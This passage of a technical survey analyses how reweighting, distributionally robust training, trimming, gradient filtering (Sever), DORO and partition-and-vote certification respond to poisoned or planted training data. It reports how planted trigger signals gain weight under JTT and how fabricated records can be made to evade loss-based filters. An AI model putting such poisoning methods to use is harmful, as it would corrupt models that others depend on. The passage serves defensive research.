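The numerator is the average weight of a minority record, and the denominator is the average weight of any record. Suppose the minority is 5% of the data, λ is 20, and the initial classifier is wrong on 90% of the minority's records and 10% of all records. The average weight is then 18.1 for the minority and 2.9 overall, so the minority's effective size, which is its share of the total weight, is about 0.31.

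These weights raise the marked records from 10% of the data to 69%, a total-variation distance of 0.59. Someone who uses JTT may unknowingly accept this radius, even though they would never choose one so large to guard against a few per cent of false records.

The formula can also give the minority less weight. If the group is 20% of the data and the initial classifier has already learned the group's signal, with an error rate of 2% on the group's records and 10% overall, the group's effective size falls to about 9.5%.

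A planted signal's success depends on both effective size and the weights of the clean records that compete with it. Ben-Dov and colleagues add a correction for these weights to the planted-signal theorem. To see how much the weights can matter, suppose 1% of clean records contain the signal, all with the same label, which differs from the planted one. Suppose also that both classifiers predict whichever label has more weight among the records with the signal.

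| Minority's share of the data | Label predicted by ERM | Label predicted by JTT, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | Clean | Clean |
| 0.05% to 1% | Clean | Planted |
| 1% to 17% | Planted | Clean |
| Above 17% | Planted | Planted |

With a minority of 0.5%, the initial classifier fits the clean records that carry the signal, so JTT marks the minority's records and counts them as 10%, against 1% for those clean records. With a minority of 5%, the initial classifier fits the minority's records instead, so JTT marks the clean records with the signal and counts them as 19%, against 5% for the minority. In practice, the initial classifier is deliberately too weak to fit the data this closely, so the boundaries would be less sharp.

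### Small groups gain and large groups lose

Ben-Dov and colleagues tested two reweighting methods, JTT and Learning from Failure, against ERM. Learning from Failure trains two classifiers at once. The first has a loss function that encourages it to learn the easy patterns. The second trains on weighted records, and each record's weight is its loss under the first classifier divided by the sum of its losses under both. A record with a loss of 1.8 under the first classifier and 0.2 under the second has a weight of 0.9.

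Their synthetic data consist of points spread evenly over a square, labelled by whether they lie to the left or right of centre. The minority moved its points into the lower half of the square and gave them the target label. The researchers also used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In these photographs, the minority changed every second pixel in every second row by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change the human eye can hardly detect.

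On both datasets, a small group had more success against JTT and Learning from Failure than against ERM, and a large group had less. The reversal came at a group share of about 0.2 on the synthetic data and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Ben-Dov and colleagues use the JTT formula to explain that the reversal happens because the initial classifier gets a small group's records wrong and a large group's right.

The synthetic signal is common, covering half of the clean data. An optimal classifier would predict the planted label throughout the lower half only if the group exceeded a third of the data. The reversal at 0.2 suggests that the ERM classifier learned the signal at a smaller group size than an optimal one would, so the exact crossing points probably depend on the model as well as the data.

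Tail-average training was less predictable. On Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images of land or water birds on land or water backgrounds, the success of a group of 30% swung between its lowest and highest levels from one pass through the data to the next.

For example, suppose 1% of the data are minority records with the signal and the planted label, 0.8% are clean records with the signal and another label, and the classifier fits everything else. The best classifier for these data predicts the planted label when the signal is present, so it gets the 0.8% wrong. An adversary with $r=0.01$ raises the weight of those records to 1.8%, and the best classifier for the new weights predicts the clean label. That classifier gets the minority's 1% wrong, the adversary raises the weight of those records to 2%, and the next classifier switches back. If each new classifier is fitted only to the latest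 weights, the switching never ends.

### Why the validation set decides the outcome

When success changes from one training pass to the next, the result depends on when training stops. Learners usually keep the version with the highest accuracy on a validation set, so anyone who influences that set also affects which version is kept.

Ben-Dov and colleagues analyse an idealized form of this procedure. Let β be the minority's share of the validation data, $f$ the chosen classifier and $f_\alpha$ the optimal classifier for the training distribution. If β is larger than α, the validation distribution is a mixture of the training distribution and extra minority records:

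$$P_V=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,P^*+\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}\,P.$$

Accuracy on $P^*$ is the same thing as the signal's success $S$, and no classifier is more accurate than $f_\alpha$ on $P$. Any gain in validation accuracy, $A_V$, must therefore come from the extra minority records, which gives

$$S(f)-S(f_\alpha)\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\,\bigl(A_V(f)-A_V(f_\alpha)\bigr).$$

The published Proposition 3.3 omits the factor $1-\alpha$, so it is slightly too strong. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the two differences are equal, but the published version requires one to be at least twice the other. The omission is harmless when the minority is small. For example, if the minority has 0.1% of the training data and 10.1% of the validation data, a classifier that gains 5 points of validation accuracy must raise the signal's success by about 50 points, with or without the factor.

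Experiments on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, with the minority's share of the training set at 0.1% and 10%, agree with this account. Under ERM, a 10% share of the training set was enough for the minority to succeed nearly every time, and its share of the validation set made almost no difference. Under tail-average training, the validation share mattered far more than the training share.

When Ben-Dov and colleagues kept the validation set clean and stopped tail-average training on Waterbirds at the highest validation accuracy, the minority had no success at all. They attribute this to the absence of the signal from the validation set. Absence alone would make validation accuracy indifferent to the signal, however, and some of the chosen classifiers would then have learned it by chance. The mixture argument suggests a better reason. With $\beta=0$ the inequality reverses:

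$$S(f)\le S(f_\alpha)-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\bigl(A_V(f)-A_V(f_\alpha)\bigr).$$

A classifier can be more accurate than $f_\alpha$ on clean data only if the signal is less successful. For a group of 30%, a gain of 10 points in clean accuracy lowers the signal's success by at least 23 points.

The same protection may fail for a rare signal. In the earlier example of a 1% minority, the signal changed clean accuracy too little to detect with 10,000 test records, so a clean validation set of that size could not be used to tell reliably whether a classifier had learned the signal.

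In the running example, the constant also depends on the validation data if the learner uses them to choose the radius, because training with radius $r$ produces $0.1+r$ for $r$ up to 0.4. If the minority supplies 30% of the validation records, all of them ones, and the rest are zeros, the learner picks $r=0.2$ and predicts 0.3, although the minority supplied only 10% of the training data. If the validation records are clean, they are all zeros, and the learner picks $r=0$ and predicts 0.1. Clean validation data can thus remove the extra weight, but the learner would have to discard the ones in the training data to predict the correct value of 0, because no radius brings the prediction below the ERM answer of 0.1.

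### Evidence from poisoning attacks

Later work on collective action has mostly turned to other questions. Gauthier and colleagues study sample size, Karan and colleagues study members' mistakes, and Battiloro and colleagues study several groups acting at once. The closest independent evidence on reweighting comes from research on poisoning that Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues presented at a conference in the same year, 2024, so it is not a replication.

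In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with JTT on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of face photographs that the classifier sorts by hair colour. They planted records amounting to 1% of the training set, or 2% when the attack was meant to reduce accuracy on one group. JTT marked 95% to 97% of the smallest genuine subgroup, which it was designed to find, but it also marked 98% to 100% of the planted records. It marked 5% to 10% of the large groups.

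To isolate the effect of the extra weight, they also ran JTT after removing the planted records from the marked set by hand. The planted records stayed in the training data but counted only once. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Dataset and attack | Success without extra weight | Success with standard JTT | Test accuracy without extra weight | Test accuracy with standard JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
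| CelebA, trigger pattern with false labels | 0.3% | 97.7% | 83.6% | 82.6% |
| Waterbirds, trigger pattern with false labels | 0.5% | 20.4% | 91.0% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 0.8% | 31.4% | 90.8% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, altered images with true labels | 13.3% | 20.0% | 91.3% | 89.9% |

On CelebA, the extra weight made an attack that had almost always failed succeed almost every time. Test accuracy fell by only one point, and accuracy on the worst-served group stayed at about 79%, so neither of the usual measures would have revealed the attack. The last row is weak evidence because each run had five target images, so the difference between 13.3% and 20.0% is one image out of fifteen.

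A second method, GEORGE, groups the training records by how a classifier represents them internally and then gives more weight to groups with high loss. It placed 98.5% of the planted Waterbirds records in its smallest cluster, and the attack's success rate rose from 0.4% to 15.8%.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, planted records have higher losses than genuine subgroup records. They assume the attacker flips the labels of records from the best-fitted group. If the initial classifier gives those records' true labels an average probability of 0.95, it gives the flipped labels an average of only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.30 it might give the true labels of a badly fitted subgroup. Any loss threshold low enough to mark most of the subgroup then marks most of the planted records too.

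The theorem's conditions are strict. In this example, for a planted record to have the higher loss at least 90% of the time, the theorem requires the probabilities within each group to have a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. When the losses are this well separated, a learner could in principle add an upper threshold and leave the planted records unmarked. In the running example, a genuine subgroup and a planted one have exactly the same losses, which is a more basic obstacle.

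A trusted set of clean records can help only if it includes the subgroup. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that defences based on such a set typically use 10 to 1,000 records, drawn in the same proportions as the clean data. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population would contribute about ten records to the largest of these sets and probably none to the smallest. The researchers expect such defences to mistake genuine subgroup records for planted ones unless someone deliberately collects enough trusted examples from each group, which can be difficult.

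## Learning by discarding suspect data

Optimistic learning minimizes the loss under the most favourable distribution in the ball instead of the least favourable one. It can therefore discard the ones in the running example, which pessimistic training cannot do at any radius. Blanchet and colleagues call the set of distributions it searches a rectification set. This set contains the distributions that the data might have had before contamination, given the sample the learner received. They use optimistic learning to explain the estimators of classical robust statistics, which try to undo contamination.

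### Why optimism amounts to trimming

For a fixed model, the lowest expected loss in the ball comes from moving a probability of $r$ from the highest losses to the lowest. With the ten losses 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 and $r=0.2$, the probability on 0.9 and 1.0 moves to 0.1, and the expected loss falls from 0.55 to 0.38. In general,

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=r\,m+(1-r)\,T_r(\ell),$$

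where $m$ is the smallest loss on any possible outcome and $T_r$ is the average loss over the best-fitted fraction $1-r$ of the data. This is the formula for the worst case turned upside down.

If the learner assumes Huber's mixture instead, the candidates are the distributions $Q$ for which $P=(1-r)Q+rR$. The best case is then $T_r$ alone, which is 0.45 for the ten losses. To minimize $T_r$, the learner discards the worst-fitted fraction $r$ of the data and fits the rest, which is called trimming. When every model fits some conceivable outcome perfectly, $m=0$ and the learner selects the same model under both assumptions.

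In the running example, discarding the worst-fitted 10% removes the ones, and the best constant for the remaining data is $c=0$, which is correct if a minority fabricated the ones. Trimming also prevents the minority from gaining influence by fabricating extreme values. If the fabricated outcomes were 1,000 instead of 1, ERM would predict 100 and trimming would still predict 0.

If the ones are a genuine subgroup, trimming removes it from the data. The mean loss on clean data rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, but the loss on each member of the subgroup rises from 0.81 to 1. Trimming can also distort the prediction when it removes only part of a subgroup. If 20% of clean outcomes are 1 and the learner discards half of these ones, or 10% of the data, the constant it predicts falls from 0.2 to 0.11 even though no data were manipulated.

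Trimming recovers the clean answer when one model fits nearly all the clean records well and the manipulated records badly. Otherwise, for losses between 0 and 1, its guarantee is no better than that of ERM. The optimistic learner chooses a distribution within $r$ of $P$, and the clean distribution $P_0$ is within $\alpha$ of $P$, so the chosen distribution is at most $\alpha+r$ from $P_0$. If $r$ is at least $\alpha$, the search includes $P_0$, so the loss it finds is no higher than the best clean loss. The chosen model's clean loss therefore exceeds the best clean loss by at most $\alpha+r$. When $r=\alpha$, this bound is $2\alpha$, the same as for ERM.

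Optimistic training does not help against a planted signal when the loss only counts errors. A classifier that is wrong on a share $e$ of the training data has a best-case error of $\max(e-r,0)$. Suppose a minority of 1% plants a signal and $r$ is also 1%. A classifier that learns the signal makes no training errors, and one that ignores it is wrong on 1% of the data. Both have a best-case error of zero, so minimizing that error does not favor the classifier that ignores the signal. As with worst-case training, any difference from ERM has to come from a graded loss or an explicit choice of records.

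### Iterative trimming

Minimizing the trimmed loss exactly is hard, because which records to discard depends on the model and the model depends on which records remain. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, alternate between the two choices:

1. Train a model on all the records (this step is optional).
2. Compute every record's loss under the current model.
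3. Keep the fraction $1-r$ with the smallest losses.
4. Update the model on those records, and return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

The update can be a complete refit or some steps of stochastic gradient descent. A record discarded in one round can return in the next, because step 2 covers the whole dataset.

With a complete refit, the trimmed loss never rises from one round to the next, because step 3 keeps the records with the lowest loss under the current model and step 4 then minimizes the loss on those records. The procedure can still stop at a poor solution. Suppose 60% of outcomes are genuine and equal 0, 40% are fabricated and equal 1, and the learner discards 40% of the records. If the learner starts from the ERM constant of 0.4, the first round removes the fabricated records and the constant becomes 0. If it starts from 1, the genuine records have the larger loss, so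 the first round removes two thirds of them and the constant becomes 2/3. The genuine records still have the larger loss, so the procedure stays at 2/3. In this example the starting point matters only when the fabricated records exceed a third of the data, but a model with many parameters can have many more poor solutions at which the procedure stops.

### Fabricated records that fit well

A minority that knows about trimming can submit records that the model will fit. Suppose clean outcomes lie evenly between −1 and 1, so the best constant is 0, and a minority of 10% reports 0.8 every time. ERM predicts 0.08. The records it fits worst are genuine ones near −1 and 1, so a learner that discards 10% of the data removes those and keeps every fabricated record. After one round, the constant is 0.16. From then on, the learner discards only records near −1, and the constant settles at about 0.19,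 which is more than double the error of ERM without trimming.

The same thing happens with real attacks. Methods that limit the effect of records with large losses do poorly against coordinated manipulation because correlated outliers often have lower loss than the real data under the learned model. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) confirmed this earlier finding in their experiments for *Sever*.

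The minority designs its planted signal to be easy to fit. Once a classifier has learned to associate an unusual character with "software developer", it has almost no loss on the minority's résumés, and the records with large losses are unusual but honest ones. The learner would have to discard the fabricated records before the model learns the signal. A deliberately weak first classifier, as in Just Train Twice, makes this possible, but in the experiments described earlier it also misclassified nearly all of the smallest genuine subgroup. A learner that discarded every record this classifier misclassified would have lost nearly all of that subgroup too.

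### Filtering by gradients

Sever is a method that looks for coordinated influence instead of large losses. To move a model's parameters, a small minority needs gradients that are large and point in a similar direction, and this increases the variance of the gradients in that direction. The method works with any base learner:

1. Train the model on the current records.
2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
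3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient in each row.
4. Score each record by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a cutoff at random between zero and the largest score, remove every record that reaches it, and return to step 1.

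The threshold is a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$, the assumed maximum variance of clean gradients in any direction. (The printed pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of $\sigma$, which cannot be right because the sum grows with the number of records.) The random cutoff removes each record with probability proportional to its score, so if the manipulated records account for most of the total score, each round removes more manipulated records than clean ones on average.

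In the running example, the ERM constant of 0.1 gives each zero a gradient of 0.2 and each one a gradient of −1.8. Their scores are 0.04 and 3.24, and the average score over the sample is 0.36. If the learner expects clean gradients to vary much less than that, the first round removes all the ones, so the next constant is 0. It also keeps all the zeros with a probability of about 99%. If the learner instead allows for a variance of 0.36, which is the true value when the ones are genuine, it removes nothing and predicts 0.1. Choosing σ therefore requires knowledge about clean data that the sample cannot supply.

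Sever also avoids the mistake that trimming makes when the minority reports 0.8. The fabricated records raise the variance of the outcomes only from 0.333 to 0.358. A learner that is given the clean variance and tolerates slightly more removes no records and keeps the ERM constant of 0.08.

### What the gradient filter guarantees

The main theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues allows an adversary to inspect the clean sample and replace a fraction α of it. It makes two assumptions about a set of good records that makes up at least $1-\alpha$ of the data, and both must hold for every value of the parameters:

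- The variance of the good records' gradients is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction.
- The average gradient of the good records is within $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the gradient of the clean expected loss.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then finds parameters at which the gradient of the clean expected loss is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ plus the base learner's tolerance. This holds even if the loss is not convex, but a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss. If the loss is convex and the parameters lie in a set of radius $R$, the clean loss exceeds its minimum over that set by at most order $R\sigma\sqrt\alpha$. If the expected loss also has curvature of at least $\xi$ in every direction, the excess is at most of order $\alpha\sigma^2/\xi$.

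The square root follows from a short calculation. Suppose the minority's gradients all lie at a distance $D$ from the clean average, in the same direction. They shift the average by about $\alpha D$ and add about $\alpha D^2$ to the variance. They escape the filter only if the added variance does not greatly exceed $\sigma^2$, so $D$ can be at most about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$ and the shift at most about $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$. A minority of 1% can therefore shift the average gradient by roughly $0.1\sigma$.

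No learner can do much better if it knows only a bound on the variance. Suppose 1% of clean outcomes are 10 and the rest are 0. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is just under 1. If a minority reports all the tens as zeros, the data look the same as if every clean outcome were 0, so any estimate of the mean is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. The tens may again be a real subgroup that the minority has hidden.

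The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which is the main advantage over simpler filters. Suppose each gradient has 10,000 components, each with a variance of 1, so that a typical clean gradient lies about 100 from the average. If a minority of 1% places all its gradients at a single point 100 from the average, a filter that uses only distance will not detect them, yet they move the average by 1, ten times the bound of about 0.1. Sever finds them easily because they raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 100. Estimating that variance requires a number of records roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by α, which here means on the order of a million records.

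In an experiment on spam classification with 1% corrupted records, Sever had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier detectors and 3% for training on uncorrupted data. In a drug-design task with 10% corrupted records, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever, 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives, and 1.23 without corruption. The attacks included recent ones that researchers had designed to evade outlier detectors. However, all the attacks only added records, whereas the theorem also allows removals.

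Sever still lost 4.4 percentage points in the spam experiment. An ERM learner that minimized its error count would lose at most two points to a minority of 1%, apart from sampling error. Much of the damage must therefore come from minimizing a surrogate for the error count, or from limited data, and Sever repairs only part of it.

The theorem also does not rule out a planted signal, because it concerns the average gradient on clean data, where a rare signal hardly appears. A minority making up 0.1% of the data can also have gradients of about $32\sigma$ in a common direction before the variance it adds reaches $\sigma^2$.

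### Discarding some records and giving others more weight

A learner may have to deal with bad training records and also serve a small subgroup well. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could do both without knowing who belongs to which group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, gave an early answer, which trims the data first and then applies DRO to what remains. With the tail average as the DRO objective, the learner solves

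$$\min_\theta\ \min_{P'}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_q(\ell;P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad P=(1-r)P'+rR\ \text{ for some }R.$$

The best choice of $P'$ discards the worst-fitted fraction $r$ of the training data, and the tail average then covers the worst-fitted fraction $q$ of the rest. For the ten losses with $r=0.2$ and $q=0.5$, DORO discards 0.9 and 1.0 and averages 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to get 0.65. The ordinary tail average for the same $q$ is 0.80.

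Suppose that half of the ones in the running example are genuine and half are fabricated, and that the genuine subgroup will later double its share. DORO with $r=0.05$ discards half of the ones, and it does not matter which half because they are identical. The ones that are left make up 5.3% of the remaining data. Training with $q=0.5$ doubles their weight, so the constant is 0.105, which is correct.

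If the genuine ones were twos instead, they would be the worst-fitted records, so DORO would discard the whole subgroup and double the weight of the fabricated ones. The method therefore relies on fabricated records fitting worse than every subgroup the learner wants to protect. That assumption is plausible for typing errors, but a coordinated minority can choose records that violate it.

The algorithm applies the rule to each batch. It sorts the losses, drops the largest ones, computes the tail average of the rest, and takes a gradient step. Unlike iterative trimming, it needs no retraining, and it also works when data arrive continuously. It drops $rn$ records, rounded down, where $n$ is the batch size, so with $r=0.005$ it drops none from batches of fewer than 200.

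The theory assumes Huber's mixture and a nonnegative loss. Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest DORO objective has a clean tail average within order

$$s_{2k}\,\alpha^{1-1/(2k)}$$

of the best possible, if the learner discards the right share, $r=\alpha$. Here $s_{2k}$ is the $2k$-th root of the average of $\ell^{2k}$ on clean data, and the hidden constant depends on $q$ and $k$. If only the average squared loss is bounded ($k=1$), the error scales as $\sqrt\alpha$. As $k$ grows, the rate approaches α. They also construct distributions for which no learner achieves a better rate.

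A second theorem bounds the loss of the worst-served group. If the smallest group has a share $q$ of the clean data and the root mean square loss is at most $s$, the group's loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3s}{q}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

With $q=0.1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $s=0.3$, the second quantity is about 0.90, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the theorem promises very little.

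### What the DORO experiments found

Zhai and colleagues first tested whether outliers explain DRO's poor performance on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. On the original data, two DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then trained an ERM model and removed the 200 records with the highest losses. They did this five times, leaving 4,049 of the 5,049 records. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable.

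This is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing the hardest fifth of a dataset makes the task easier whether or not those records are errors. In a more convincing follow-up, they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset. ERM performed only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became much less accurate and less stable.

The main comparison used COMPAS, the CelebA face photographs and CivilComments, online comments that the classifier sorts by toxicity. The table gives test accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. The χ² method is a form of DRO that uses a smoother divergence than total variation.

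| Dataset | ERM | Tail average | Tail average with DORO | χ² DRO | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO did better than the corresponding DRO method in every row, but several of the differences are small. On CelebA, the 95% confidence intervals for χ² DRO with and without DORO overlap almost completely, while the improvement for the tail average, from 66.4% to 72.2%, is clear. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO consistently improves average accuracy too, but in their own results for χ² DRO on CelebA, average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. ERM reached 95.0%, so both robust methods gave up more than ten points of average accuracy to do better on the worst group.

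Training also became steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across training passes fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for the tail average, while ERM's was 0.7.

The researchers selected $q$, $r$ and the final model by accuracy on the worst group in a validation set with known group membership, which a learner may not have. They tried several selection rules without group labels and found none satisfactory. Accuracy on CelebA's worst group was highest when DORO discarded 0.5% of the data, and they conjecture that this is close to the true share of bad records. Every outlier in these experiments occurred naturally or came from random label flips, and none came from a coordinated minority. The experiments therefore show that discarding helps DRO with ordinary noise, but they don't test how well it withstands manipulation.

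### Combining corruption with small movements

Other methods allow for a few arbitrary changes and also for small changes to many records. They combine total variation with a distance that measures how far records move. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, use two parameters, a corrupted fraction α and a Wasserstein radius ρ. Their distance between two distributions is the smallest Wasserstein distance that remains after changing a share α of one of them:

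$$W^{\alpha}(P,Q)=\min_{P':\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\le\alpha}W(P',Q).$$

The learner minimizes the largest expected loss over distributions that are within ρ of the training distribution on this scale and satisfy an assumption about clean data, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction. This restriction can turn a pessimistic method into one that ignores outliers. In the running example with $\rho=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the learner chooses the constant 0.2 without the restriction. Assuming that clean outcomes have a variance of at most 0.01 limits the clean share of ones to about 1%, and the learner then chooses a constant of about 0.01.

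With bounded variance and data in $d$ dimensions, Nietert and colleagues prove that the clean loss exceeds the best possible by at most order

$$L\,(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\alpha}),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the best model's loss changes as a record moves. They also show that no method can improve on this rate for every family of losses with that limit. The dimension matters a great deal: for $\alpha=0.01$ and $d=100$, the second term is 1, compared with 0.1 in one dimension. If the loss depends on the data through only $k$ linear combinations of the features, the bound depends on $k$ instead of $d$. With a finite sample, ρ must also cover sampling error, which shrinks very slowly when there are many dimensions.

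To make the problem computable, Nietert and colleagues first estimate the clean mean with a trimmed mean of each coordinate, then replace the variance restriction with a limit on the average squared distance from that estimate. For suitable convex problems, the result is a convex optimization problem of finite size. In their experiments on simple regression and classification tasks with contaminated data, the method outperformed ordinary Wasserstein DRO.

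Li and colleagues criticize this method because it turns into a tail average as ρ goes to zero. But they state the problem without the restriction on clean distributions, and the running example shows how much that restriction can change the answer. They report the same limit for the computable version, whose restriction is looser. The objection is therefore strongest when the learner knows little about the clean data.

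### A guarantee without outlier removal

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, protect against three problems with three parameters. A set of possible errors covers small measurement noise in every record, a fraction α covers records that are entirely wrong, and a radius κ in Kullback–Leibler divergence covers sampling error. Without sampling error, the worst case is the total-variation formula from earlier in a slightly different form:

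$$\alpha M+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}(\tilde\ell),$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is the largest loss that noise of the allowed size could be hiding at each record.

Their main theorem is that, with $N$ records, the predicted loss is at least the true clean loss for all models at once, except with a probability of order $e^{-\kappa N}$. This guarantee does not depend on how flexible the models are. If we ignore the constant factor, a failure probability of 5% with 10,000 records requires a κ of about 0.0003. More data allow a smaller κ but not a smaller α. They also prove that any other prediction with the same guarantee is at least as high for every model.

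The theory requires a continuous loss and a bounded, closed set of possible outcomes, and the learner must be able to compute $\tilde\ell$. In a portfolio experiment with real stock data, the method gave a better trade-off between risk and return than four alternatives, including Wasserstein DRO.

Bennouna and Van Parys acknowledge that their method gives more influence to badly fitted records, which is the opposite of the advice in robust statistics. They make no structural assumptions about clean data, such as bounded variance, and they argue that identifying outliers makes sense only with such assumptions, which the running example supports.

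But their guarantee differs from Sever's. It ensures that the true loss is no higher than the predicted loss, without ensuring that the model is close to the best one. In the running example, with $\alpha=0.1$ and no noise or sampling error, their method chooses the pessimistic constant 0.2, although 0 would be the best choice if a minority fabricated the ones.

### Separating bad training records from later shift

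Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method that handles both data corruption and distribution shift. It should reduce to ordinary learning from corrupted data when there is no later shift, and to ordinary DRO when there is no corruption. Their method uses a separate parameter for each problem. An adversary replaces a fraction α of the training sample, and the test distribution lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean distribution, not the corrupted one.

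The method covers linear predictors $w\cdot x$ with a convex loss whose slope in the prediction is at most ζ, such as the logistic loss or the absolute error. For these losses, the worst case over the Wasserstein ball has a simple form when only the inputs can move and the labels stay fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(w;x,y)]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert.$$

If the inputs move by ρ on average, the predictions change by at most $\rho\lVert w\rVert$ on average, so the mean loss changes by at most $\rho\zeta\lVert w\rVert$. The algorithm can therefore protect against later shift by penalizing large $\lVert w\rVert$, and it never has to give badly fitted records more weight.

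The algorithm must still minimize this expression without access to clean data. Each update uses an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the slope of its loss. The algorithm computes this average with a robust estimator that filters out directions of excess variance, much as Sever does. The slope of the loss is bounded, so the factors are bounded too, and the clean inputs still have bounded variance after the multiplication. The estimate is therefore accurate to order $\sigma\zeta\sqrt\alpha$ at every step, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of clean inputs in every direction.

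The resulting theorem says that, with probability 0.99, the learned model's worst-case loss over the ball around $P_0$ exceeds the best possible by at most order

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt\alpha,$$

where $w^*$ is the best set of weights. The required number of records is of order $d\log d/\alpha$ for weights of bounded size. Reducing the error by half requires a corrupted fraction one quarter as large. Unlike the bound of Nietert and colleagues, the error does not grow with the dimension unless $\lVert w^*\rVert$ does.

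DORO has no comparable guarantee for its algorithm. Li and colleagues point out that Zhai and colleagues prove results about the exact minimizer of the DORO objective but do not show that the algorithm comes close to it. Li and colleagues' result is stronger but holds only in a narrow setting that excludes neural networks and squared loss. They prove it but report no experiments in the main paper.

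Their ball offers some protection against planted signals that a total-variation ball lacks. Suppose adding the signal moves an input by a distance of at most ρ, as a faint pattern in a photograph might. Then the distribution in which every input carries the signal, with its correct label, lies within ρ of the clean distribution, even though the total-variation distance between them may be close to 1. The theorem therefore covers the model's loss on inputs with the signal. This protection ends when the signal moves inputs further than ρ, and it means little for text, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a résumé with an unusual character and one without it. For such signals, a learner can train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote on each prediction.

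## Guarantees for every training set within the bound

Training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote can guarantee that the prediction on a particular input would be the same for every training set close to the one the learner received. The earlier bounds don't guarantee this, because they limit only a model's average loss and so permit any amount of damage on inputs that are rare enough.

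Total variation again measures how close. By the coupling argument given earlier, a minority that replaces $k$ of the $N$ records in a training set changes its empirical distribution from $\hat P$ to some $\hat P'$ with

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,\hat P')\le \frac{k}{N}.$$

Conversely, if the empirical distributions of two datasets of $N$ records are within $k/N$ of each other in total variation, replacing at most $k$ records turns one dataset into the other, apart from the order of the records. A guarantee against any $k$ replacements therefore covers every training set in a total-variation ball of radius $k/N$ around the original.

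### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, build such a guarantee from ordinary classifiers:

1. Compute a hash of each record, which is a fixed function that turns the record into a whole number, and use it to assign the record to one of $m$ parts.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. For a new input, count how many classifiers predict each label, and return the label with the most votes. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed order.

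The hash depends only on the record (for images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values), so adding or removing one record never moves another record to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same classifier. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the records in each part and fixing the random seeds.

Each insertion or deletion therefore changes at most one vote. A changed vote narrows the gap between the winner and the runner-up by at most 2, because the winner may lose a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the prediction survives any

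$$\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, or sometimes one fewer if a tie would go to the other label.

Suppose the training set is split into 250 parts, and the votes are 150 for the winner, 60 for the runner-up and 40 for other labels. The gap is 90, so the certificate covers about 45 insertions or deletions, which is under 0.1% of a dataset of 50,000. A replacement counts as two changes, because it deletes a record from one part and may insert the new one into another. The certificate therefore covers 22 replacements, which is a total-variation radius of 0.00044.

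The certificate is valid even if a minority has already altered the data the learner computes it from. If the clean dataset is within 45 changes of the one the learner has, training on the clean dataset would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the minority's changes too.

The guarantee also applies to inputs that contain a planted signal, however rare the signal is in clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the signal alone must not mislead classifiers trained on clean data. If a résumé contains an unusual character and the vote gap is 90, a group that added 45 résumés to the training set cannot have determined the predicted skill.

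### Certified sizes and clean accuracy

That example is much more favourable than typical results. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, and on GTSRB, which has 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the median certified size, the largest number of changes for which at least half of all test images have a correct and certified prediction.

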